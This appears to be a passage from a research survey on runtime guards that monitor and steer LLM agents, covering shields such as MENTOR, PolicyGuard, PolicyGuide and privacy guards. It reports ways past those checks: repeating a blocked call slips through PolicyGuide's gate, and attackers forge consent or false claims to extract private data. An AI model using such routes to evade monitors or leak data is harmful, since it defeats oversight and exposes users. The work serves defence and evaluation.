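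Llama 3.1, the weakest model, often failed to follow written advice. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, the agent had to treat a patient with low magnesium and check which foods were in stock before giving any. Without a shield, it gave the patient milk straight away and failed. The prompt shield blocked this and suggested checking the inventory, but the agent made other calls, tried the milk again and never checked. The token shield stopped the agent from writing the call to give food and made the inventory check more likely. The agent then checked, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

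Results on another benchmark, AgentOrca, suggest that this weakness depends on the task. Without a shield, Llama 3.1 never passed a banking task five times out of five. Its rate of doing so was 76% with the prompt shield and 43% with the token shield. On healthcare tasks, the rate was 0% without a shield, 85% with the prompt shield and 59% with the token shield. Agents could make up to 200 calls on AgentOrca, compared with 40 on MANTRA, which may have given the model more chances to act on the advice.

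The token shield scored lower than the prompt shield in 9 of the 16 cases on MANTRA and in all 8 on AgentOrca. This is surprising because the token shield adds binding guidance to the same veto and written advice. One possible cause is a difference in settings. Models usually discard their least likely tokens before choosing one, but Anand and colleagues turned this off for the token shield to avoid removing the tokens they wanted to boost. The models may then have picked poor tokens more often, so the experiments can't show whether the token-level guidance itself was harmful.

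The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because Anand and colleagues report a second set of scores for the unshielded agents, and some differ a lot from those above. Gemma 4 scores 42% on Sneaky Sasquatch instead of 23%, and Qwen3.6 scores 39% on the retail tasks instead of 21%. Against these scores, Gemma 4 still improves greatly with the prompt shield, but Qwen3.6 gains almost nothing on retail.

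The shield made success more consistent but did not always increase the number of tasks the agent could solve. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five attempts (Pass^5) rose from 49% to 63%, while the share it solved at least once in five attempts fell from 95% to 86%. A mistake in the shield could explain the fall, because a wrong rule can block the correct solution on every attempt, whereas an unshielded agent sometimes succeeds by chance.

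### Comparison with other safeguards

On MANTRA, Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and Progent. In Progent, a language model writes limits on the arguments of tool calls, and ordinary code enforces them. These rules don't refer to earlier calls, so they can't require, for example, a vulnerability scan before software is installed. A language model can rewrite the rules during a run, but in the Operations tasks this changed a blocked call to an allowed one only once.

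MENTOR usually did better than all three, but AgentSpec sometimes scored higher. On Pass^5, AgentSpec scored 77% to MENTOR's 70% on Operations tasks with Qwen3.6, and 33% to 31% on retail tasks with Qwen3. AgentSpec also had a slightly higher success rate on single attempts with Qwen3.6, at 84% to 79% on Operations and 51% to 49% on retail. These gaps are small relative to the standard errors, so they are better read as ties. Kamath and colleagues found a similar exception for their own system, Agent-C. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed 38.7% and Agent-C 35.8%, although AgentSpec's agents followed the rules in only 79% of tasks.

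The choice of tests may favor MENTOR. The researchers who built it also built MANTRA, the only test on which they ran the rival safeguards. AgentOrca comes from another group, so MENTOR's large gains on it are good evidence that MENTOR beats having no shield, but don't show that it beats other shields. Anand and colleagues left Agent-C out of the comparison because they considered its code unreleased, although Kamath and colleagues' paper links to a repository.

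They also ran a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, but excluded it from the main results because its scoring program doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In one set of tasks, agents had to look up a patient's details, such as insurance status, and then use them to register the patient. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the program counted as successes, 68% had a registration that didn't match what the agent had looked up. Scores that miss such errors understate the benefit of any safeguard that prevents them.

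### Did the advice cause the improvement?

MENTOR's results don't show whether the advice matters, because Anand and colleagues never removed it while keeping the veto. They varied the model that translates the manual, the method for writing AgentSpec's rules, and the labeler.

The closest comparison uses AgentSpec with rules from MENTOR's own translation loop. MENTOR's Pass^5 was higher in 14 of 16 cases, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 58% to 19% for Qwen3 on Operations. But the two systems differ in more than the advice. AgentSpec matches free text against fixed keywords and patterns, while MENTOR uses a labeler. AgentSpec also has a different rule language and tracks unfinished obligations less fully. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

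A veto alone can raise scores like these, because an attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the task and follows the rules. When a veto blocks a call that would have broken a rule, the agent can still succeed by finding another way to complete the task. Agent-C, which doesn't suggest specific calls, raised the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the rules from 25.5% to 53.3%.

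The stalling cases do make it plausible that suggestions help, since they show agents failing for want of a next step. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run MENTOR with the same rules, labeler and veto, once with the suggestions and once with only a message that the call was blocked. (Tests of advice without any veto, covered later, address a different question.)

### Where errors enter

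The first source of error is the translation. In MENTOR's loop, a disagreement between the formal rules and the sample runs can reveal a mistake, but Claude Opus 5 produced both, so a misreading that affected both would go unnoticed. Translation by weaker models was clearly worse. The agent running on Qwen3 passed 64% of Operations tasks in all three attempts with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but only 34% with rules written by Qwen3.8.

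Other systems have the same problem. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. Of the cases the rules flagged, 95.56% were dangerous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous cases. Kamath and colleagues had more success using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the retail policy. Its translation led to the same compliance and completion rates as their handwritten version.

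A poor labeler can do even more damage. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, Qwen3 passed 80% of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks in all three attempts. With Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 or Qwen3 itself as the labeler, this fell to between 2% and 7%. Without any shield, the same agent passed at least 33% of tasks in all five attempts, so a shield with a poor labeler was much worse than no shield. On retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference. A small model that Anand and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels came close to the commercial labelers.

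Labeling errors don't affect every rule. In the travel example, they would have these consequences:

| Requirement | What the labeler must get right | Possible result of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Check the distance first | Nothing, because the calls themselves show it | None |
| No flights under 500 km | The distance | A forbidden flight goes through, or a permitted one doesn't |
| Business class only when urgent | Whether the user gave an urgent reason | An unjustified business-class booking goes through |
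| Complete the booking | Which trip the user wants | MENTOR insists on the wrong trip |

The third source of error is what the agent writes outside its tool calls. For example, it could book an economy ticket and then tell the user that the ticket is in business class.

MENTOR can still guarantee that it won't execute a call that breaks its formal rules, given the labels on record, even if the agent ignores all the advice. This is narrower than guaranteeing compliance with the manual. MENTOR enforces the requirement to complete the task less strictly. On MANTRA, it refused to let the agent finish without a booking at first, but after 25 calls it let the agent finish either way. The limit lets an agent with an impossible task stop properly, but it also means that MENTOR doesn't guarantee that the task is completed.

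Agent-C offers a similar guarantee. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C accepts leaves at least one way to satisfy the formal rules, as long as no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The theorem doesn't ensure that the agent makes every required call. If the agent tries to stop while one is missing, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

### Gates that block a recovery

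All these systems assume that the agent starts within the rules and needs to stay there, but sometimes it has to repair a violation. Suppose the agent has booked an unjustified business-class ticket. To fix this, it must cancel the ticket and then book economy. A gate that required a compliant booking after every call would block the cancellation, because the user would have no booking until the next call, so the agent could not replace the ticket.

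Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem on a small simulated power grid with overloaded lines. A language model agent had to remove the overloads, which took several actions. The gate tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulator first. If it rejected the action, the agent could propose another, up to three times per step. Zhou and colleagues compared different conditions for letting an action through, on 24 scenarios with five runs each:

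| The gate allows an action if | Full recoveries |
|---|---|
| No line is overloaded afterwards | 0 of 120 |
| The total overload grows by at most 5% | 96 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 113 of 120 |
| No new line becomes overloaded, and no existing overload grows by more than about 5% | 120 of 120 |

The first gate made recovery impossible because every route to a safe grid passed through unsafe states. The second gate checked only the total overload. If one line is overloaded by 2 units, an action might reduce this to 0.9 but overload a second line by 0.9, and the gate would accept it because the total falls from 2 to 1.8. In some runs, an early action that lowered the total left the agent in a state it didn't recover from. The last gate, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, checks each line separately.

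With $S(s)$ as the set of overloaded lines in state $s$ and $\sigma_i(s)$ as the severity of the overload on line $i$, this gate allows a move from $s$ to $s'$ if

$$S(s')\subseteq S(s)\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_i(s')\le\max\big(1.05\,\sigma_i(s),\;\sigma_i(s)+0.001\big)\ \text{ for every } i\in S(s).$$

If the simulator is accurate, no line that starts within its limit can become overloaded, whatever the agent proposes. The guarantee is looser for lines that start overloaded, since an overload may grow by up to 5% at each step, which compounds to about 48% over the eight steps of a run.

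The gate also helped the agent find a solution. In three of the scenarios, the agent recovered the grid in 1 of 21 runs without a gate and in all 21 with the recommended gate. The gate rejected bad proposals and let the agent try again, which steered it towards good ones.

This works only if the agent eventually proposes the right action. In a second simulation, of agents managing batteries in buildings, the agent running on Gemma 3 recovered in 10 of 15 runs, while agents running on three other models recovered in 14 or 15. In the scenario where the Gemma 3 agent failed to recover, the gate had accepted all its proposals, but the agent stalled before the final action that the others took.

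## Choosing when to step in

MENTOR and the other vetoes in the last section check tool calls, but a customer-service agent does much of its work by talking and can break company procedure before it calls any tool. A developer can check only the calls that change something, check every action, or advise the agent at the start of each user turn, just after the customer writes.

### A mistake that involves no tool call

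*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In its telecom tasks, the agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled the phone itself.

Suppose a customer has no signal because the company has suspended the line over an unpaid bill. The agent must first ask what the phone's status bar shows, then rule out airplane mode, a faulty SIM card and wrong network settings. Once it finds the suspension, it must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, and take the payment only after the customer accepts. It must then verify that the bill is paid before it lifts the suspension and asks the customer to restart the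 phone.

A hasty agent might start by telling the customer to reset the network settings. This skips the diagnosis, but a guard on account changes wouldn't catch it because it is only a message. The guard would first run several exchanges later, when the agent sends the payment request. If the real cause is airplane mode, the agent never needs to change the account, so the guard never runs.

| Schedule | Hasty instruction to the customer | Lifting the suspension too early |
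|---|---|---|
| Check calls that change the account | Goes through unchecked | The guard can block it |
| Check every message and tool call | The guard can block it | The guard can block it |
| Advise at each user turn | Advice may prevent it | Advice may prevent it |

Kang and colleagues, who built PolicyGuide, counted how many of the benchmark's rules require one step to follow the outcome of another. They found 27 of 50 in telecom, 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail. Most of the airline and retail rules are conditions that an agent can meet in any order before it makes a change, so a check at the moment of the change can enforce them.

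### Covering every first mistake

Kang and colleagues also worked out what a schedule must do to keep the whole procedure valid. Let $\tau$ be the record of a conversation so far, including messages and tool calls. The record is valid if some continuation would complete the procedure correctly. A first deviation is a pair $(\tau,e)$ in which $\tau$ is valid but becomes invalid when the agent takes action $e$. A schedule covers this deviation if it runs the verifier after $\tau$ and before $e$ takes effect.

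The theorem assumes an ideal, binding verifier. "Ideal" means that it allows an action exactly when the record would stay valid, and "binding" means that an action it rejects cannot take effect. With such a verifier, a schedule $S$ keeps every run valid if and only if

$$C_S = D,$$

where $D$ is the set of first deviations that can actually arise and $C_S$ is the set that the schedule covers.

The proof goes through a conversation step by step. The record starts out valid, and the customer's replies and the tools' results can't break the agent's procedure. If the agent proposes an action that would break it, a schedule with full coverage runs the verifier in time, so the action never takes effect. The record therefore stays valid at every step. Conversely, if the schedule misses even one reachable deviation, the agent can reach that point and take the wrong action unchecked. A later check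 can't repair the damage, because nothing added to an invalid record can make it valid again.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows where checks are needed. A guard on account changes is enough only if every possible first mistake is an account change. In the telecom case, the guard would also have to approve the agent's messages.

The theorem doesn't support replacing a veto with advice, because an agent that is only warned can still take the wrong action right after the warning, however often the verifier runs. As with other vetoes, full coverage doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task.

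### Checking only account changes

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) introduced ToolGuard in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. It translates a policy into program code in advance. The code runs just before each tool call, and if it finds a violation, it blocks the call and reports which rule the agent broke. On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ToolGuard raised the share that the agent handled correctly in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50%. Repeating the whole policy to the agent before each action raised it only to 27.3%. The reminder helped much less than the late veto, but it was general and didn't tell the agent which step to take next.

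Rules that depend on the conversation are hard to enforce in code. An airline agent may book a flight only after the customer has confirmed the details, but the booking call looks the same whether or not the customer has. A guard that checks only the call must therefore either block some confirmed bookings or allow some unconfirmed ones. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model that reads the whole conversation. This model checks only calls that change a customer's records, and when it blocks one, it sends the agent a description of what is missing.

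PolicyGuard's verifier needed access to the conversation. With a version that took its rules only from the raw policy text, agents succeeded in 26% of attempts at airline tasks that required a change. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from the verifier, agents succeeded in none of 104 attempts. The full version of PolicyGuard blocked 44% of the changes a GPT-5.4 agent attempted, while ToolGuard blocked 74%.

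But PolicyGuard does not check messages. Kang and colleagues point out that an agent could promise a refund without calling the tool that issues it, and PolicyGuard would not step in.

### Checking every step

Checking every action brings the verifier closer to full coverage but takes more time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard that reviews each tool call and decides whether to execute it, ask a person or refuse. Each review took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's work on a step. A guard that reviewed only tool calls would still miss the hasty instruction.

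*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that checks a message after the agent writes it but before the system accepts it. This is the right moment to stop a wrong instruction. A second check runs after a tool finishes, which is too late for a veto. Both checks steer the agent only when the run begins to drift, and the check on tool results averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger it. This avoids needless interruptions but can let a first mistake through.

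A guard that runs at every step has many chances to interrupt work that is going well. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor on labels for individual steps, because a label for the whole run doesn't show which step needed intervention. The training covers when to leave the agent alone as well as when to stop it.

### How PolicyGuide works

PolicyGuide gives advice at each user turn. Before deployment, a language model converts the company's policy into a workflow graph. Each node is a step with a condition for completing it, and the edges show which step comes next. The telecom graph has 127 nodes. People checked the graphs against the policies but did not edit them.

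Each time the customer writes, PolicyGuide does the following before the agent responds:

1. A verifier, which is another language model, matches the customer's open requests to a saved record of each request's position in the graph.
2. For each request, it walks forward from that position for as long as the conversation and tool results satisfy each step's condition.
3. It stops at the first unmet step and writes advice on what the agent should do next.
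4. Ordinary code saves the new positions and adds the advice to the agent's input.

For example, if the customer with the suspended line claims to have already paid the bill, the verifier shouldn't count that step as done. The verifier is prompted to accept facts only from tool results, so it would advise the agent to look up the bill. The customer's word is enough for choices and consent, such as agreeing to a payment.

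Some steps in the graph authorise a particular change to the account. When PolicyGuide's gate blocks an unauthorised change, the verifier runs again and the agent gets corrected advice. But the gate blocks only once per user turn, so an agent can get past it by repeating the call.

Kang and colleagues confirmed this by forcing retries from 13 saved points in conversations. The gate blocked every first attempt at an unauthorised change but let every retry through, even when the simulated agent made ten in a row or switched to a different unauthorised change. It blocked such changes again after a new user turn. A separate rule against unauthorised transfers to a human stayed in force throughout.

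Messages have no gate, and the agent can take several actions between one piece of advice and the next. PolicyGuide therefore lacks both the binding verifier and the full coverage that the theorem requires. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and present their experiments as evidence of lower risk, without claiming a guarantee.

### Results on the benchmark

The main experiments used GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives Pass^4, the share of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts. It also splits the airline tasks into those where the agent should refuse a forbidden change and those where it should complete a permitted one.

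| Tasks | No safeguard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Airline, refuse | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Airline, make a change | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Retail, all | 0.60 | – | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom, all | 0.19 | – | 0.20 | 0.61 |

PolicyGuide raised the average over the three domains from 0.42 to 0.62. Nearly all of its advantage over PolicyGuard came from telecom, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.30 to 0.53. The differences on airline and retail were small enough to be due to chance.

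PolicyGuard did better than PolicyGuide on the airline tasks that called for a refusal, scoring 1.00 against 0.92. The gap is weak evidence because it comes from two failed attempts out of 96, in two different tasks, but its direction is what one would expect if a gate that opens after one block is less strict than one that stays closed. PolicyGuide did better when the agent had to complete a change, because its advice also covered the steps leading up to the change.

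The unguided agent solved 38% of single telecom attempts, and PolicyGuide raised this to 87%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model solves 64.3% of these tasks with reasoning turned off and 98.9% at the highest reasoning setting. The test conditions may differ in other ways, but an agent that reasons for longer may not need PolicyGuide's advice to reach the right result.

The airline graph, which GPT-5.4 had written, also worked with other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pass^4 rose from 0.48 to 0.68 with the graph, compared with 0.60 under PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard again did better on refusals, scoring 1.00 against the graph's 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Pass^4 rose from 0.72 to 0.78 with either safeguard. In each case the verifier was the same model as the agent.

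Kang and colleagues also tested the agent against manipulative customers who make false claims about what they are entitled to, using 20 airline tasks from *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025). The customers obtained a forbidden change in 20% of attempts without a safeguard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. With four attempts per task, the two safeguards differ by only about three attempts out of 80. The customers weren't trying to make the agent repeat blocked calls, which is the known way past PolicyGuide's gate.

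Conversations took about 5.5 times as long with PolicyGuide as without it, and the verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of PolicyGuard added 74% to the time. PolicyGuide's verifier ran only 7 to 11 times per task, but it wrote more than 2,000 tokens each time, while SAFETY SENTRY's guard wrote about 78 per check. The length of a verifier's output can therefore matter as much as how often it runs.

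### Right result, wrong procedure

The telecom scores depend only on the final state of the phone and account, so they don't show whether the agent skipped a step. Such errors are common. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service tasks in regulated industries, 80% of the runs that reached the right result had not followed the required process. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on Barres and colleagues' benchmark, but many violations were minor, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

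Kang and colleagues therefore listed the required steps for telecom and their order, and checked 160 attempts per system against the list. The agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 56% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 17.5% without a safeguard, and 13% with PolicyGuard. PolicyGuard thus did not help the agent follow the whole procedure, as we would expect from the coverage theorem for a guard on account changes.

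Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 attempts that reached the right result broke the procedure. Another 18 attempts failed outright. In ten, the verifier instructed the agent to transfer the customer to a human although a permitted repair was available. In the other eight, the agent told the customer that a transfer was needed but didn't make it before the next user turn. A check before the agent's message went out could have caught that omission.

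### Acting earlier or keeping track

PolicyGuide differs from PolicyGuard in when it acts and how it tracks the procedure. Two reduced versions of PolicyGuide help separate the effects of these two differences. One keeps the verifier, its schedule and its notes on open requests but replaces the graph with the raw policy, so there is no saved position. The other puts the graph in the agent's prompt and removes the verifier, the advice and the gate. The table shows the results on 40 telecom tasks, with four attempts each.

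| System | Pass^4 | Attempts with the right result | Share of those that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.25 | 79 of 160 | 35% |
| PolicyGuard | 0.33 | 88 of 160 | 24% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.33 | 78 of 160 | 81% |
| PolicyGuide without the graph | 0.35 | 104 of 160 | 65% |
| PolicyGuide | 0.68 | 142 of 160 | 63% |

Early advice without the graph had little effect on Pass^4, which was only one task higher than with PolicyGuard. But successful attempts followed the procedure far more often, at 65% instead of 24%. Adding the graph and saved positions left that share almost unchanged and nearly doubled Pass^4. On telecom, then, acting earlier mainly improved how the agent worked, while keeping track of the procedure mainly improved how reliably it finished. (The shares in the last column come from different sets of successful attempts, so small differences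 between them mean little.)

The other domains also suggest that early advice isn't enough to improve reliability. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide without the graph scored 0.52, below PolicyGuard's 0.58. On 40 retail tasks, PolicyGuide without the graph scored 0.58, the same as an agent with no safeguard, while the full version scored 0.73.

Giving the agent the graph didn't work well either. On retail, it lowered Pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.35. In telecom, the agent succeeded no more often than without a safeguard, although its successful attempts followed the procedure more often than with any other version. Barres and colleagues had likewise found that writing a policy as a workflow helped agents only slightly. The agent seems to need something else to keep track of where it is in the procedure. *Beyond IVR* (2026) supports this with a design in which software controls the agent's progress through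 a procedure and changes its prompt at each stage. GPT-4o-mini followed policy better with this design than the more capable GPT-4o did with a fixed prompt.

These comparisons don't show that the early schedule is unnecessary, because Kang and colleagues never tested a verifier that tracks the graph but steps in only at account changes. Such a verifier could not help with a problem like airplane mode, where the agent makes no account change. They also didn't test PolicyGuide's advice with a gate that stays closed, though they suggest one for deployments that need stricter control. That version could keep the advice on what to tell the customer while preventing the agent from getting an unauthorised change through by trying again. But if the verifier wrongly blocked a permitted change, the change would stay blocked until the verifier corrected itself.

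## Guiding an agent that handles private information

PolicyGuide can track an agent's place in a procedure because the company has written the procedure down, but nobody has listed everything that Mike may learn about Emily. The usual account of rules about sharing personal information is contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that a flow of information is proper only if it fits the norms of its setting.

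Some of these norms concern what kind of information belongs in a setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who may appropriately tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary. Others concern who may pass the information on and to whom. The doctor may discuss the condition with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Researchers who apply the theory to language models usually describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the conditions on sharing it, such as consent or confidentiality.

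In the office example, Emily may give David her ID number because he is her assistant, but David may not give it to Mike. The two flows differ only in sender and recipient. A flat ban on sending ID numbers would keep Emily's number from Mike, but it would also stop David from giving it to the payroll office.

### Why these norms strain a shield

A shield needs a specification, but most of these privacy norms don't have one, and people disagree about what the norms require. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of workplace tasks based on regulations and company procedures, with each fact labelled as appropriate or inappropriate for the task. Human experts who checked a sample agreed with the labels in 86.5% of cases.

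Information an agent may share also tends to come with information it must keep private. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol almost never shared personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it shared 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact the task needed, such as the medical appointment that makes a colleague unavailable at ten. A shield that can only allow or veto the whole message would either reveal the appointment or withhold the fact that the colleague is unavailable.

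Language models often recognise the privacy norm when asked about it directly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, found that a model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time, yet leaked some of it in 33.1% of cases when acting as an agent. In its written reasoning, the model rarely considered privacy and focused on finishing the task. A reminder at the right moment might therefore help a good deal.

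### Three defences in one simulation

Wen and colleagues tested this idea with the instructor model, in a method they call Contextualized Defense Instructing. They posted the work in March 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

Each simulation has three agents that communicate through copies of Gmail, Messenger and Facebook. One belongs to the person the information is about, one to the sender who receives it from that person, and one to a recipient who tries to get it from the sender. In one scenario, a student volunteers at a maths fair, and her professor's agent knows both her shift and her grades. The fair's coordinator is allowed to know the shift but not the grades, and the coordinator's agent tries to get both.

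The researchers took the sensitive items from PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark, and had GPT-5 invent the permitted ones. They used 15 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. Another language model reviewed the messages to determine which items the recipient had obtained.

They compared three ways to protect the information, each at a different point in the agent's loop:

| Defence | When it acts | What the agent receives | Binding? |
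|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Once, at the start | A fixed instruction to respect privacy | No |
| Guarding | After the agent proposes to send something | An error message, if the guard blocks it | Yes |
| Instructing | After a tool returns something, such as a new email | Advice about this particular situation | No |

The guard model outputs a decision $f_t$ on the proposed action $a_t$. The result the agent receives is

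$$o_t=\begin{cases}\text{the result of executing } a_t & \text{if } f_t=\text{allow},\\ \text{“Error due to privacy violations”} & \text{if } f_t=\text{block}.\end{cases}$$

The instructor model $\mathcal{LM}_I$ instead turns the context so far into a note $h_t$, which the system adds to the context before the agent chooses its next action:

$$h_t=\mathcal{LM}_I(\mathcal{C}_{\le t}),\qquad a_{t+1}=\mathcal{LM}_A(\mathcal{C}_{\le t}\cup\{h_t\}).$$

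### Scoring privacy and helpfulness

Suppose a scenario has $N_s$ shareable and $N_u$ unshareable items, and the recipient obtains $n_s$ and $n_u$ of them. Wen and colleagues define three scores:

$$\text{Privacy preservation}=1-\frac{n_u}{N_u},\qquad \text{Helpfulness}=\frac{n_s}{N_s},$$

$$\text{Appropriate disclosure}=\frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_u+N_s}.$$

Appropriate disclosure, their main measure, is the harmonic mean of helpfulness and the share of disclosed items that were permitted. For Emily's meeting time and ID number, $N_s=N_u=1$, and the scores are:

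| What Mike receives | Privacy preservation | Helpfulness | Appropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Only the time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The main measure therefore ranks an agent that reveals everything well above one that stays silent. That may be reasonable for the date of a party, but few people would accept it for an ID number. The ranking also puts vetoes at a disadvantage, because a cautious veto leaves the agent silent. For these reasons, the two separate scores are more informative.

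### Results without training

Wen and colleagues first used ordinary language models as guards and instructors. The table gives the scores in percent, and those for the guard and the instructor are averages over five models.

| Requester | Score | No defence | Prompting | Guarding | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Privacy preservation | 35.5 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 81.2 | 73.1 | 82.0 | 86.9 |
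| Ordinary | Appropriate disclosure | 66.1 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| Strategic attacker | Privacy preservation | 8.8 | 11.8 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| Strategic attacker | Helpfulness | 94.9 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Strategic attacker | Appropriate disclosure | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 71.4 |

The guard did poorly because it allowed messages it should have blocked. Its reasoning showed one cause: it concluded that the sender could pass on sensitive data because nobody had blocked that data from reaching the sender. Under contextual integrity, this inference is a mistake because it ignores the change of recipient.

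Models with extra safety training were no better. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, is meant to apply a written policy, but nobody had written one for these scenarios. As a guard, it protected 41.3% of the unshareable items, while the base version protected 60.7%.

GPT-5 produced the strategic attackers by writing many versions of the recipient's instructions, studying the runs that leaked the most and writing new versions, for ten rounds. Some attackers forged a message of consent from the person concerned. Others stated a false credit score and asked the sender to correct it, or asked only whether a grade was above 90. Under these attacks, the undefended agent's privacy score fell from 35.5% to 8.8%, but its appropriate disclosure rose slightly because it also shared more of the permitted items.

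Wen and colleagues searched for attacks against the instructor running on Qwen3-4B, then used the same attacks on the other defences. If this choice affected the results, it probably put the instructor at a disadvantage.

### Training on failures

Wen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B separately as a guard and as an instructor. They ran the 15 training scenarios 20 times under attack and kept 185 conversations for training. They cut each conversation off just before the decision that mattered instead of replaying it in full.

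For the guard, that was the first action that shared data. The model received a reward of 1 for blocking a leak or allowing a harmless message, and 0 otherwise.

To train the instructor, they removed the first note that had failed to prevent a leak, along with everything after it. The instructor wrote a new note, the agent took one more action, and the reward was the resulting appropriate disclosure score. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO then made higher-scoring notes more likely. The instructor had to learn what good advice looks like from the agent's responses alone.

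The choice of reward mattered a great deal. These are the instructor's results on the 100 new scenarios:

| Reward during training | Privacy preservation | Helpfulness | Appropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy preservation only | 97.4% | 48.0% | 63.8% |
| Appropriate disclosure only | 45.0% | 87.4% | 72.3% |
| Privacy preservation for 400 steps, then appropriate disclosure for 200 | 94.2% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

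An instructor rewarded only for privacy advised the agent to share almost nothing without explicit authorisation. One rewarded only for appropriate disclosure kept fewer of the protected items private than the untrained instructor, which kept 70.0% of them private. Wen and colleagues attribute this drop to a noisy reward early in training. Another cause may be that, in the scoring example, sharing everything already earns two thirds of the maximum. The warm-up on privacy avoided the problem, although an instructor trained on only five scenarios did well without it.

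Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports a similar trade-off when the agent's own model does the privacy reasoning. When Mistral-7B reasoned about what to share, its leak rate fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Training with rewards for completing the task and penalties for improper disclosure raised its helpfulness to 1.84, with a leak rate of 31.1%.

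### Results after training

For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues also had GPT-5 improve the fixed prompt over ten rounds. They then tested all three defences on the 100 new scenarios. They also reran the attack search on the 15 training scenarios, this time against each trained defence. The table gives the percentages for privacy preservation, helpfulness and appropriate disclosure, in that order.

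| Trained defence | New scenarios | Renewed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 85.1 / 82.7 / 83.8 | 55.1 / 87.0 / 75.0 |
| Guarding | 83.6 / 69.0 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 81.0 / 70.2 |
| Instructing | 94.2 / 80.6 / 86.5 | 79.5 / 84.5 / 82.4 |

The instructor protected more items than the guard and let more permitted ones through. Its privacy advantage was largest under renewed attack. Small changes in wording, such as asking for an event's title instead of its details, could get past the trained guard. The improved prompt had a similar weakness because it relied on a long list of prohibitions drawn from earlier attacks.

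Training made the guard stricter but lowered the agent's helpfulness on new scenarios from 79.3% to 69.0%. When a blocked message mixed permitted and forbidden items, the agent often couldn't tell which items were forbidden. It tried slightly different versions, the guard blocked those too, and the agent eventually gave up on sharing anything.

On new scenarios, though, the improved prompt did almost as well as the instructor. With GPT-4.1, a stronger agent, it did slightly better, with appropriate disclosure at 93.5% compared with 91.0% for the instructor. A capable agent may need only a good general procedure for deciding what to share.

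### Does guidance beat a veto?

These results favour this instructor over this guard, but they don't show that guidance beats vetoes in general. The two were trained with different rewards, and they also differed in timing, authority and content, as noted at the start.

The content of the message probably explains much of the gap in helpfulness. In one case from Wen and colleagues, the trained guard identified the credit score and home address as sensitive in its reasoning, but the agent received only the generic error. Passing on the reasoning would have shown the agent what to remove while keeping the veto in force. Wen and colleagues didn't test a guard that explains its blocks.

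The generic error also did less harm to stronger agents, which can work out what went wrong. Under the trained guard, helpfulness was 49.6% for the GPT-4.1 nano agent, 69.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and 79.6% for GPT-4.1.

The gap in privacy has a different cause. A guard can stop any message, so an item leaks only if the guard model allows the message that contains it. The 16.4% of protected items that leaked in the new scenarios did so because the guard misjudged messages, and making it advisory could not have prevented those leaks. The instructor's training signal was richer because its reward depended on which items the agent went on to share. The guard could earn its full reward by spotting a single forbidden item in a message, so it never had to learn to classify the rest.

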